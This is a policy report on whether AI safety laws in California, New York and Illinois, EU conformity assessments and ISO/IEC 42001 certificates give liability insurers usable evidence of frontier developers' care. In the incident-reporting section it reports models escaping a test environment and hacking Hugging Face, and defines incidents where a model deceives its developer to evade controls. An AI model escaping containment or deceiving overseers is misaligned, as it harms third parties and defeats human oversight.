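# Regulatory compliance and safety standards as evidence of AI developers' care for liability insurers

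## What an insurer must be able to prove before it can reward care

In liability insurance, an insurer charges a premium and pays the damages its customer owes to others. Drivers, doctors and factory owners buy it, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to do so. A developer might need it if its model gave dangerous medical advice, helped someone break into a hospital's computers or reproduced a book without permission, and a court then ordered the developer to pay. The firms with the most at stake are the frontier developers, a small group that trains the most capable general-purpose models and includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

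Insurers offer AI developers little cover. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). By comparison, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case. CSIS gives several reasons why insurers hold back from AI. The most basic, in its view, is that they cannot check whether a customer has the risk controls it claims to have.

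Lawmakers and standards bodies have started to make developers document their safety practices. Transparency laws in American states, the European Union's conformity assessments (its procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements) and certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI work within an organization) produce documents that an insurer could write into a policy. Whether these documents would help depends on what the insurer needs evidence for.

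An insurer needs evidence of care, meaning the effort and money a developer puts into preventing harm to others, for example by testing a model before release, delaying a launch, or hiring people to watch for misuse. An uninsured developer that can afford to pay damages has a financial reason to take care, since it would have to pay for any accident it failed to prevent. Insurance weakens that reason, an effect economists call moral hazard. This can happen without bad faith. A manager choosing between two more weeks of testing and an earlier launch has less reason to choose the testing when the insurer would pay for the accidents it prevents.

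Adverse selection arises earlier, when firms decide whether to buy cover. An insurer that cannot tell firms apart has to charge them all the same price, so the safest firms subsidise the riskiest. The safest then buy less cover or none, the average customer becomes riskier, and the insurer has to raise the price again. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports a survey of 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions at companies in six countries. Companies that used generative AI often, or had already suffered severe failures with it, had higher demand for AI cover. This pattern fits adverse selection, but a company with more at stake would want more cover even if its insurer knew everything about it. The survey also covered businesses that use AI, which may differ from those that build it.

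Behind both problems lies an observability gap: the developer knows more about its own care than its insurer can see.

### Seeing, proving and contracting

A contract can depend only on a contractible signal, a fact that both parties can observe and a court can verify. Suppose an underwriter (the person at an insurer who decides whether to offer cover and at what price) spends a day at a developer and becomes convinced that the head of safety has no power to stop a launch. The insurer can act on this evidence about the developer's care at once by quoting a higher price or declining to quote, since it does not ordinarily have to prove its grounds for a quote in court. But it cannot sensibly promise to halve the premium if the head of safety "has real authority", because the two sides would disagree about whether that had come true, and a judge would have no good way to settle the matter.

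Some facts are easy to prove in court but hard for an insurer to observe while the policy runs. A developer's server logs may show beyond dispute whether it ran a promised test in March, and a court could order the developer to hand them over, but the insurer will not see them during the policy unless the policy gives it a right to look. Other facts, such as the existence of a certificate, are easy to observe and prove, but it is an open question whether they have anything to do with care.

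*AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (Ge and Zhu, 2023) presents a formal model in which a company that makes diagnostic software chooses its effort privately and the insurer sees only the losses that follow. The policy sets the premium and the share of the loss covered based on "observable and contractable events." Effort is not one of these events, so the insurer must set both terms knowing that the company will then choose whatever level of effort suits it.

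Courts work under a similar restriction. Under the negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law demands, and a court cannot demand a precaution it cannot observe. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so it has a reason to take unobservable precautions as well, because they reduce the amount it has to pay. Once the insurer pays for the harm instead, the firm loses that reason unless the insurer finds a way to restore it.

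### What insurance does to care

The standard analysis comes from Shavell's *On Liability and Insurance* (1982), and the later survey summarizes it. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *h* the harm an accident would do, and *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises. The total cost to society is *x + p(x)h*, which is smallest when the firm spends *x\**. The firm is strictly liable, dislikes risk, and can buy insurance at a fair premium, meaning one equal to the insurer's expected payout.

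If the insurer can observe *x*, it charges *p(x)h* for full cover. The firm then pays *x* for care and *p(x)h* for insurance. Society would want it to minimize this same total, so it chooses *x\**. Full insurance doesn't reduce care here, because the premium gives the firm the incentive that the threat of damages used to provide.

If the insurer cannot observe the firm's care *x*, the premium cannot depend on *x*, and a fully covered firm would gain nothing from taking care. The insurer anticipates this and charges for it, so the firm does better to buy partial cover. It insures an amount *c* below *h* and bears the remaining *h − c* itself, which gives it some reason to take care. In general, though, its care still differs from *x\**, and it bears a risk that it would have paid to transfer. Shavell shows that the government still has no grounds for restricting liability insurance, provided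 that victims are fully compensated.

The proviso fails when the firm is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court might award. Even a large AI developer could be in this position, because a catastrophe could cost more than it owns. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 in assets who might cause $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person can lose no more than $100,000, so cutting the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $100 to them. With $500,000 of compulsory cover from an insurer that can observe the person's level of care, the same precaution lowers the premium by $500, so insurance gives them more reason to take care than liability alone.

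If the insurer cannot observe how much care its customers take, compulsory cover weakens their incentive to be careful instead of strengthening it, even for people whom an accident would bankrupt anyway. Someone who starts with $100,000 and pays a $10,000 premium has only $90,000 left to lose, and so has slightly less reason to be careful. Compulsory cover can then be worse than a rule that anyone entering the activity must own a minimum amount of assets.

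In theory, an insurer that cannot observe how much care its customers take should sell them only partial cover, but markets do not always supply it. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, observed that American physicians typically carry virtually complete cover. Danzon explained that doctors want protection against courts wrongly finding them negligent, and that an insurer has less reason to mount a strong legal defense when its customer bears part of the loss. AI developers, who face unsettled law and expensive litigation, might want full cover for the same reasons. An insurer that sells them full cover needs other evidence that they take care.

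### Which signals belong in the contract

Few signals of care are perfect, and *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) shows when an imperfect one is worth using. In its model, a principal (here the insurer) cannot see the effort of an agent (the developer), but both observe an outcome and a further, possibly noisy, signal. Holmstrom proved that a contract using the signal can make both parties better off if, and only if, the signal adds information about effort beyond what the outcome reveals. This result is called the informativeness principle.

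The condition has an exact form. Write *e* for effort, *L* for the loss and *s* for the signal. The signal is worthless when the joint probability of *L* and *s*, given *e*, splits into two factors:

*P(L, s | e) = A(L, s) × B(L, e)*

Effort then appears only in the part that contains the loss, so the signal adds nothing about effort once the loss is known. If the probability does not split this way, the signal belongs in the contract. The best contract adjusts the agent's pay according to how strong the evidence is that the agent fell short of the agreed effort. One of Holmstrom's examples is a repairer whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If pay can also depend on which part failed, the repairer need not be penalized for parts that no maintenance would have saved.

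The principle is especially important for rare disasters, because the loss record alone reveals so little about care. If careful developers have a 2% chance of a disaster each year and careless ones 6%, then 98% of the first group and 94% of the second will have nothing to report in any given year. An insurer that starts with even odds that a developer is careful should raise that probability to only about 60% after ten years without a disaster. It would therefore take a long time to tell careful developers from careless ones by their losses alone.

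The principle is also weaker than it seems. Holmstrom's result shows that an informative signal has some value, but not how much, and it assumes that gathering the signal and writing it into the contract costs nothing. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017) show that an informative signal can have no value when the payment cannot be adjusted to reflect it, as may happen when the agent has limited liability. A developer with no assets left to lose is in that position. Holmstrom's method also tests only whether the agent would gain from a small change in effort, whereas a firm may be weighing a large one, such as closing a safety team. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) provides a revised condition that covers large changes.

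Occasional monitoring can be useful. Holmstrom notes that a principal can save money by checking only after a bad outcome or at random. If the check is precise and the penalty heavy, even a low probability of being checked can make the agent act as agreed. Insurance contracts can include both kinds of check.

### Where evidence can enter a policy

The first place is the application, in which the developer answers questions about its testing, security and past incidents. The answers affect the price, and because they are in writing, the insurer can later check them against the facts. But they describe the developer on the day it applied, and moral hazard concerns what it does in the months afterward.

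A condition of cover is a term the insured must meet during the policy period for the insurer to owe payment, such as holding a certificate throughout the year or running a named test before each release. Insurance law varies on whether an insurer can refuse a claim over a breach. A premium credit is milder. It reduces the price in return for a stated practice or certificate, and a developer that lapses can lose the discount but keep the cover. An exclusion removes a type of loss from the policy, such as harm from a model that the developer released without outside testing. This gives the developer a reason to test, because it would have to pay for an untested model's damage itself, or the victims would bear the loss if it couldn't pay.

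Unlike these other terms, an audit right produces evidence, because it lets the insurer or an expert it hires inspect records or systems during the policy or after a claim. Without one, the insurer may need a lawsuit to establish whether a policyholder met a condition about its internal practices. Jia and colleagues suggest that AI insurers combine several such terms and require model audits, third-party certificates, reporting duties and limits on use.

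Regulatory documents could serve at any of these points, and certificates suit conditions and credits especially well because it is easy to prove they exist. If an insurer has seen something it could not prove, it can still act on it at renewal by raising the price or declining to renew. Holmstrom describes something similar in employment, where firms use monitoring information that appears in no contract and concern for their reputation keeps them from abusing it. But the insurer has to wait for renewal, and a developer that expects a worse quote can switch to an insurer that has seen less.

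### A certificate in numbers

To see how much a certificate might achieve, suppose an insurer fully covers 100 of the careful developers, each with a 2% chance of disaster a year, and 100 of the careless ones, each with a 6% chance. If a disaster costs $100 million, the expected loss is $2 million a year for a careful firm and $6 million for a careless one. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it has to charge every firm $4 million a year to break even, leaving aside its own costs and profit.

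If 90% of careful firms and 30% of careless ones obtain a certificate, the certified group contains 90 careful and 30 careless firms, with total expected losses of $360 million, or $3 million per firm. The uncertified group contains 10 careful and 70 careless firms, with total expected losses of $440 million, or $5.5 million per firm. The insurer can therefore offer each certified firm a premium credit of $2.5 million. The certificate is also a good predictor of care, because a certified firm has a 75% probability of being careful, which is higher than ten clean years could establish.

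The certificate discount does much less to reward care. A careless firm that becomes careful raises its chance of a certificate from 30% to 90%. If the mix of firms in the market stays the same, that saves the firm an expected 0.6 × $2.5 million, or $1.5 million, a year in premium, but its care prevents $4 million of expected loss. The firm would therefore gain from a safety program costing $1 million but skip one costing $3 million, even though the more expensive program would leave society $1 million better off.

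| What the insurer can price on | Careful firm's expected premium | Careless firm's expected premium | Saving from care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4m | $4m | $0 |
| Certificate that 90% of careful and 30% of careless firms obtain | $3.25m | $4.75m | $1.5m |
| Certificate that 90% of both obtain | $4m | $4m | $0 |
| Care itself | $2m | $6m | $4m |

The third row shows what happens if careless firms learn to pass as often as careful ones. The certificate then carries no information, the premium returns to $4 million for everybody, and being careful no longer saves a firm money on insurance. Raising its chance of passing from 30% to 90% is worth the same $1.5 million to a careless firm whether it improves its safety or its paperwork, so it will take the cheaper route.

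An insurer with no certificate to rely on could create the same $1.5 million incentive by making each firm pay the first $37.5 million of any loss, because care lowers the chance of paying that sum by four percentage points. A firm with less than $37.5 million to lose has more reason to take care under full cover with the certificate than under liability alone, while a richer firm has less. Frontier developers are far richer than that, so for a loss of this size the certificate would restore only part of the incentive that full cover removes.

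A condition of cover could do better, if the insurer can prove a breach. Suppose every firm pays the same premium and the policy requires care itself. A careless firm has a 6% chance of a $100 million loss. If the insurer could prove carelessness after two losses out of three, the firm would expect to bear $4 million a year in uninsured losses. That would restore the full incentive to take care, and the insurer wouldn't need to inspect the firm until something had gone wrong. This assumes that the insurer never wrongly finds a careful firm careless, that the courts uphold the refusal to pay, and that the firm has $100 million. If the insurer could prove carelessness after only one loss in ten, the incentive would shrink to $600,000 a year.

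### Predicting losses and rewarding care

Suppose instead that the 2% and 6% differ only because of the kind of product each group of firms sells, say translation software in one and laboratory assistants in the other, and not because of care. Suppose too that translation firms obtain the certificate more often because their customers ask for it. The insurer would record the same pass rates, the same losses, and the same $3 million and $5.5 million premiums. The certificate would still predict losses and help against adverse selection, since the safer firms would no longer face a price that drives them away. But no firm could lower its premium by taking more care.

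A signal such as certification predicts losses if the firms that have it lose less on average, which an insurer can test by comparing certified with uncertified firms. Using the signal rewards care only if taking more care makes a firm more likely to have it, and the firm gets a lower premium or better cover as a result. To test this, the insurer has to find out what happens when a given firm changes what it does.

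A signal can reward care even when it predicts almost nothing. In Holmstrom's model, the principal can work out in advance how much effort the contract will lead to, so it learns nothing new about the agent from a bad signal. The contract still penalizes bad signals because the prospect of a penalty sustains the effort. An insurer that sets every premium at the expected loss cannot commit to such a penalty, and its discount shrinks as more firms respond to it. If 90% of the firms in the example were careful, an uncertified firm's expected loss would be lower, the gap between the two premiums would narrow to about $1.6 million, and the yearly saving from care would fall from $1.5 million to just under $1 million. A credit or condition that the insurer commits to in advance does not weaken this way, though competitors may undercut it.

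The two properties sometimes occur together. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a study of American car insurance in which drivers could accept monitoring in exchange for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, so the choice helped the insurer predict losses. Those who accepted then became 30% safer, which is the effect of a reward. That second effect may not carry over to AI developers, because the car insurer monitored the driving directly, while a developer's certificate may rest on documents the developer prepared months earlier.

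Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and favors a larger role for insurers, also warns that a firm can reduce a liability insurer's losses without reducing harm. Those losses are payments on claims, which a firm can reduce by, for example, destroying the records that would show its negligence. Such a practice would pass both tests because firms that adopted it would cost their insurer less and the discount would encourage others to adopt it, but as many people would be hurt as before.

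## What state frontier AI laws make developers disclose

Insurers can easily gather some evidence of care because the law already requires developers to produce it. Three American states have passed such laws for frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027, although Illinois delays its most demanding duties until 2028.

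SB 53, whose full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), was the template. Much of its wording recurs in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced an earlier version of the RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The three texts differ mainly in who checks the documents, how fast developers must report incidents, and the penalties for violations.

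| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish and follow a safety framework | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
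| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |

### Who has to disclose

All three laws apply to frontier developers, which they define by computing power. A company qualifies once it starts training a general-purpose model that will use more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The main duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue. California's legislators had earlier set that threshold at $100 million and planned to require independent audits from 2030. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they dropped both to address opponents' concerns.

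A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million only has to publish a basic transparency report when it releases a model. The report gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use, little of which bears on care. Smaller developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalties for such statements apply only to large developers. Revenue is an odd test for an insurer's purposes, because a company can build a dangerous model before it has many customers. A smaller firm is also more likely to be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for all the harm it causes. On Shavell's analysis, insurance could improve care most among judgment-proof firms if the insurer can observe their care, but the disclosures required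 of smaller developers reveal almost nothing about it.

Catastrophic risk is also defined narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A safety framework does not have to cover medical advice or copyright, which seem more likely to produce claims. The property threshold is more than three times the insurance cover OpenAI reportedly had in 2025. An insurer would have to assume that a developer that is careful about catastrophes is also careful about smaller harms, though this may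 well be true.

### Promises that developers write for themselves

The central document is the safety framework. A large developer must write one, publish it, implement it and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the mitigations it applies
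- its use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- the risks of using its models inside the company.

None of the three laws specifies a threshold, a test or a minimum mitigation. The developer chooses these itself and is then legally required to do what it said it would.

Suppose one developer promises not to release a model until an outside laboratory has tested whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, while a competitor promises to consider outside testing where appropriate. If both release a model without an outside test, the first developer has broken the law and the competitor probably hasn't. An insurer that gave a premium credit to every developer that complied with its own framework would reward the loose promise at least as readily as the firm one. Developers can see when drafting their frameworks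 that a more exact promise makes a breach easier to prove.

There is a reasonable case for letting developers design their own practices. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, Ziosi (2026) explains that California trusts frontier companies to do this because they hold much of the relevant expertise, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. But claims must be specific to be verified, and the report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements the law. New York's wording is a little stricter, requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches"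 each one.

An insurer would therefore have to read a framework sentence by sentence. A promise not to release a model before an outside laboratory has reported on it is close to a contractible signal, because the insurer can compare the date of the report with the date of release. The insurer could make that promise a condition of cover. Copying the wording into the policy would be safer than referring to the framework, because the developer may rewrite the framework during the policy period and has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

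### What the public sees and what only the state sees

When a large developer releases a model, its transparency report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The developer may include these summaries in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model. An insurer can check the part about outside evaluators by asking them, but it would have more trouble checking the results, because the developer has to publish only a summary and can withhold the underlying tests. Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which should make developers easier to compare but won't show whether a summary is accurate.

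Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

Developers must disclose some information to the state but not to the public. A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model until it gives outsiders access. For models used internally, a large developer must instead send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. These summaries and reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from public records laws, so an insurer cannot get them by asking the state.

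An insurer could still get the summaries or an unredacted framework from the developer, because the confidentiality rules bind officials and nothing in the three laws stops a developer from sharing these documents with its insurer. The insurer would have to bargain for that access, either during the application or through an audit right. The five-year rule makes an audit right more valuable, because the unredacted framework should still exist when a claim arrives.

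An insurer could also ask about internal warnings. In California and Illinois, large developers must give employees who manage these risks an anonymous way to report concerns, and must share those reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer who signs an insurance application should therefore know about the reports. Both states' laws protect these employees when they take concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but do not list insurers. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

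### Which incidents count

The 15-day and 72-hour deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", and few incidents qualify. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. Other harm qualifies only when a catastrophic risk has materialized. An incident that has harmed nobody qualifies only if a model got around the developer's controls or monitoring by deceiving the developer. The deception must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk and have occurred outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

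In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. None of these incidents triggered California's SB 53, and OpenAI itself revealed the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold. OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, has since asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information.

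A liability insurer would want to know about such an event, because a break-in at another company is an obvious ground for a claim and reveals a good deal about the developer's controls. The insurer cannot rely on SB 53 to make the developer disclose it, but can set a lower reporting threshold in its own policy, such as requiring notice whenever a model escapes a test environment, whether or not anyone is harmed.

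The high threshold also limits how much useful data the laws can give insurers. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that mandatory reporting can build the data sets that insurers need to measure AI risk, and cites cyber insurance as a precedent. Most early cyber policies covered only data breaches, partly because state laws made companies report breaches of personal data and insurers had few figures on anything else. But data breaches are common enough to produce statistics, while the frontier laws mostly concern events that may not happen in a given year. The states will also publish only anonymized and aggregated incident figures, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Those figures may help insurers price cover for frontier developers as a group, but will not help them tell one developer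 from another.

### Who checks the documents

SB 53 does not require anyone to routinely check whether a developer's framework is accurate or whether the developer follows it. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports. The attorney general can sue over a false statement or a broken promise, but only after someone notices it.

New York's law does not require third-party audits, though some accounts say it does. A large developer does not have to hire outside evaluators, but it must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in assessing each model.

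The original RAISE Act, published in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had no audit requirement either, but it would have given an insurer more evidence about a developer's care. Developers would have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, where reasonably possible. State officials could have seen a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. The act also barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. None of these provisions are in the replacement, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, as MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported.

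The replacement created an office to run the law within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the New York insurers that might want to use developers' disclosures. The act lets the office pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies but does not provide for sharing them with insurers. The office's power to make rules may be more useful to insurers. It can consider further reporting or publication requirements that would serve safety and transparency, so it could in principle make developers publish facts that an insurer can check.

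New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and a developer that fails to correct false information in it faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Illinois requires a similar filing. An insurer could verify almost everything in such a statement without learning how careful the developer is, though the list of owners might help it judge whether anyone could pay a large claim.

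### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings.

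Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. The developer still decides what its processes are intended to do. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and the related disclosure duties, and explains any material deviation. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough to prevent a catastrophe. The required audit also does not cover incident reporting, which falls under a different section of the act.

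Even so, the audit could give an insurer evidence it has never had. The report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for them. An underwriter who doubted that the head of safety could stop a launch would have an outside auditor's signed opinion on that. The policy could also depend on whether the auditor reported a material deviation, which a court can settle by reading the report.

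The auditor may see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer can forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The state also receives the redacted copy. An insurer that wants the full report must ask the developer for it. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

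### What a false statement costs

All three laws forbid large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The wording is not limited to published documents, so it appears to cover false answers on an insurance application. That should make answers about catastrophic risk somewhat more reliable than those on an ordinary questionnaire.

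The penalties are too small to make the disclosures much more reliable. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for a first violation is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest developer that could face it. Only the attorney general can seek that penalty. The New York and Illinois laws cannot be enforced until they take effect in January 2027. California's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the Hugging Face hack.

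A broken promise could cost more in an ordinary lawsuit. The acts preserve other legal rights and remedies, so an injured person suing for negligence might cite a published framework as evidence of the precautions the developer knew it should take. The insurer would have to pay any damages, so it has reason to want a detailed framework when it sets a premium but a vague one when it defends a claim. Advising customers to promise less might reduce the insurer's losses without preventing any harm, which is the danger Trout describes.

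### If federal law takes over

Congress could displace the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) noted that an attempt in Congress to impose a moratorium on state AI laws failed before California enacted SB 53. In November 2026, Ziosi described the federal government as still grappling with the questions that SB 53 addresses.

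California and New York may designate a federal incident-reporting standard, and a developer that meets it satisfies the state's reporting rule. Illinois lets a designated federal regime substitute for its entire act, but only if that regime also requires independent audits.

Either change could come during a policy period. A condition requiring "compliance with SB 53" might then refer to duties that no longer existed, or to weaker federal ones. An insurer can guard against this by writing the duties into the policy. The developer would then still owe its insurer a quarterly summary even if it no longer owed one to the state.

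## What EU conformity and ISO/IEC 42001 certification attest

The European Union's AI Act sets separate rules for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or guides a medical device. The company that puts such a system on the market, which the Act calls the provider, must first take it through a conformity assessment. General-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers train, need no conformity assessment, but their developers must document them and, for the most capable models, assess and reduce the risks. ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary standard separate from the Act. Companies anywhere can adopt it and pay an outside firm to certify that they follow it.

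| Document | Who examines the work | What they examine | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU declaration of conformity after internal control | The provider itself | One high-risk product and the quality system behind it | Usually anyone, through an EU database |
| Notified body's certificate | An outside assessor | The same, with further tests if needed | Usually anyone, through the same database |
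| Model Report under the Code of Practice | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | One general-purpose model | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary in some cases |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An outside certifier | The way the organization manages its AI work | Anyone the company shows it to |

### Which products need an assessment

Annex III of the Act lists eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, hiring, education and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I when it is a safety component of a product that must undergo outside assessment under one of these laws.

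A general chatbot is on neither list. If a customer turns one into a tool for ranking job applicants, the customer becomes the provider and must carry out the assessment. The original developer must then provide technical documentation, explain known limitations and give access for testing. But the final text of the 2026 amendments, from the Council of the European Union, lifts that duty if the developer has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A frontier developer can therefore keep its chatbot out of this track with a sentence in its terms of use. Its insurer would see conformity documents only for any high-risk products the developer sells itself.

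The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I. It cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A product on sale before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although products meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For some years, then, products will often lack a declaration of conformity only because they are old, and an insurer that withheld a premium credit for that reason would be penalizing developers for the age of their products.

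### Internal control

For every area in Annex III except biometrics, the provider assesses its own product. *Annex VI* sets out three steps for this procedure, called internal control:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system, the written procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, complies with the Act.
2. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the product meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
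3. It verifies that the way it developed the product, and the way it plans to monitor it after sale, match the documentation.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the product in an EU database. *EU AI Act conformity assessment explained* (Langley, 2026) describes this as self-declaring against documented evidence.

The declaration is a good contractible signal, because the public register normally holds a copy and a court can read it. But it is weak evidence of care, since no outsider has looked at the product. The technical documentation behind it is stronger evidence, because it describes the design, the data and the test results. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years so that authorities can inspect it. An insurer that bargained for access could compare what the provider wrote before launch with what the provider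 knew at the time. Smaller companies may supply simplified documentation, so insurers will get less information from the firms most likely to be judgment-proof.

### Assessment by a notified body

A notified body is an outside organization that an EU member state has designated to assess conformity. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the procedure. The provider submits its technical documentation and a description of its quality management system, and declares that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body. The notified body first decides whether the quality system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the product's technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data where relevant. It can require more evidence or tests, and must run its own adequate tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can inspect the trained model,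 including its parameters, only after exhausting all other reasonable ways to verify conformity.

If the product passes, the notified body issues a certificate that states its conclusions and any conditions. The notified body visits periodically to audit the quality system, and the provider must tell it about any change that could affect compliance. For Annex III uses, the Act limits a certificate to four years before renewal and lets the notified body suspend or withdraw it earlier.

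This certificate is the document in the table closest to what an insurer needs. Somebody other than the developer has examined the product, and the certificate can lapse during the policy period if the developer stops doing what it promised. A policy could make its continued validity a condition of cover. One weakness is that the provider chooses and pays the notified body, though the omnibus changes who chooses for some products of frontier developers. If a developer builds a high-risk product on its own general-purpose model and the product needs outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and has a notified body carry it out on its behalf, but the provider still pays. Few products will qualify, because the rule excludes AI in the products covered by Annex I, and biometrics is the only area of Annex III in which the Act calls for a notified body.

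Even providers of biometric software can often avoid using a notified body. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, they may choose internal control if they have applied harmonized standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. They must use a notified body if the standards do not exist or if they have applied only part of them. The omnibus has a similar rule for manufacturers of Annex I products. Where a product law lets them assess themselves, they may do so only if they have also applied standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements.

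Harmonized standards also carry a presumption of conformity. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product meeting the standard complies with the law. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. According to *Article 40* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the legal requirement. For an insurer, the presumption means that a regulator would have difficulty proving a breach, but it does not show that an accident is unlikely. As more standards appear, more providers will be able to assess themselves, so insurers may see more declarations and fewer certificates from notified bodies.

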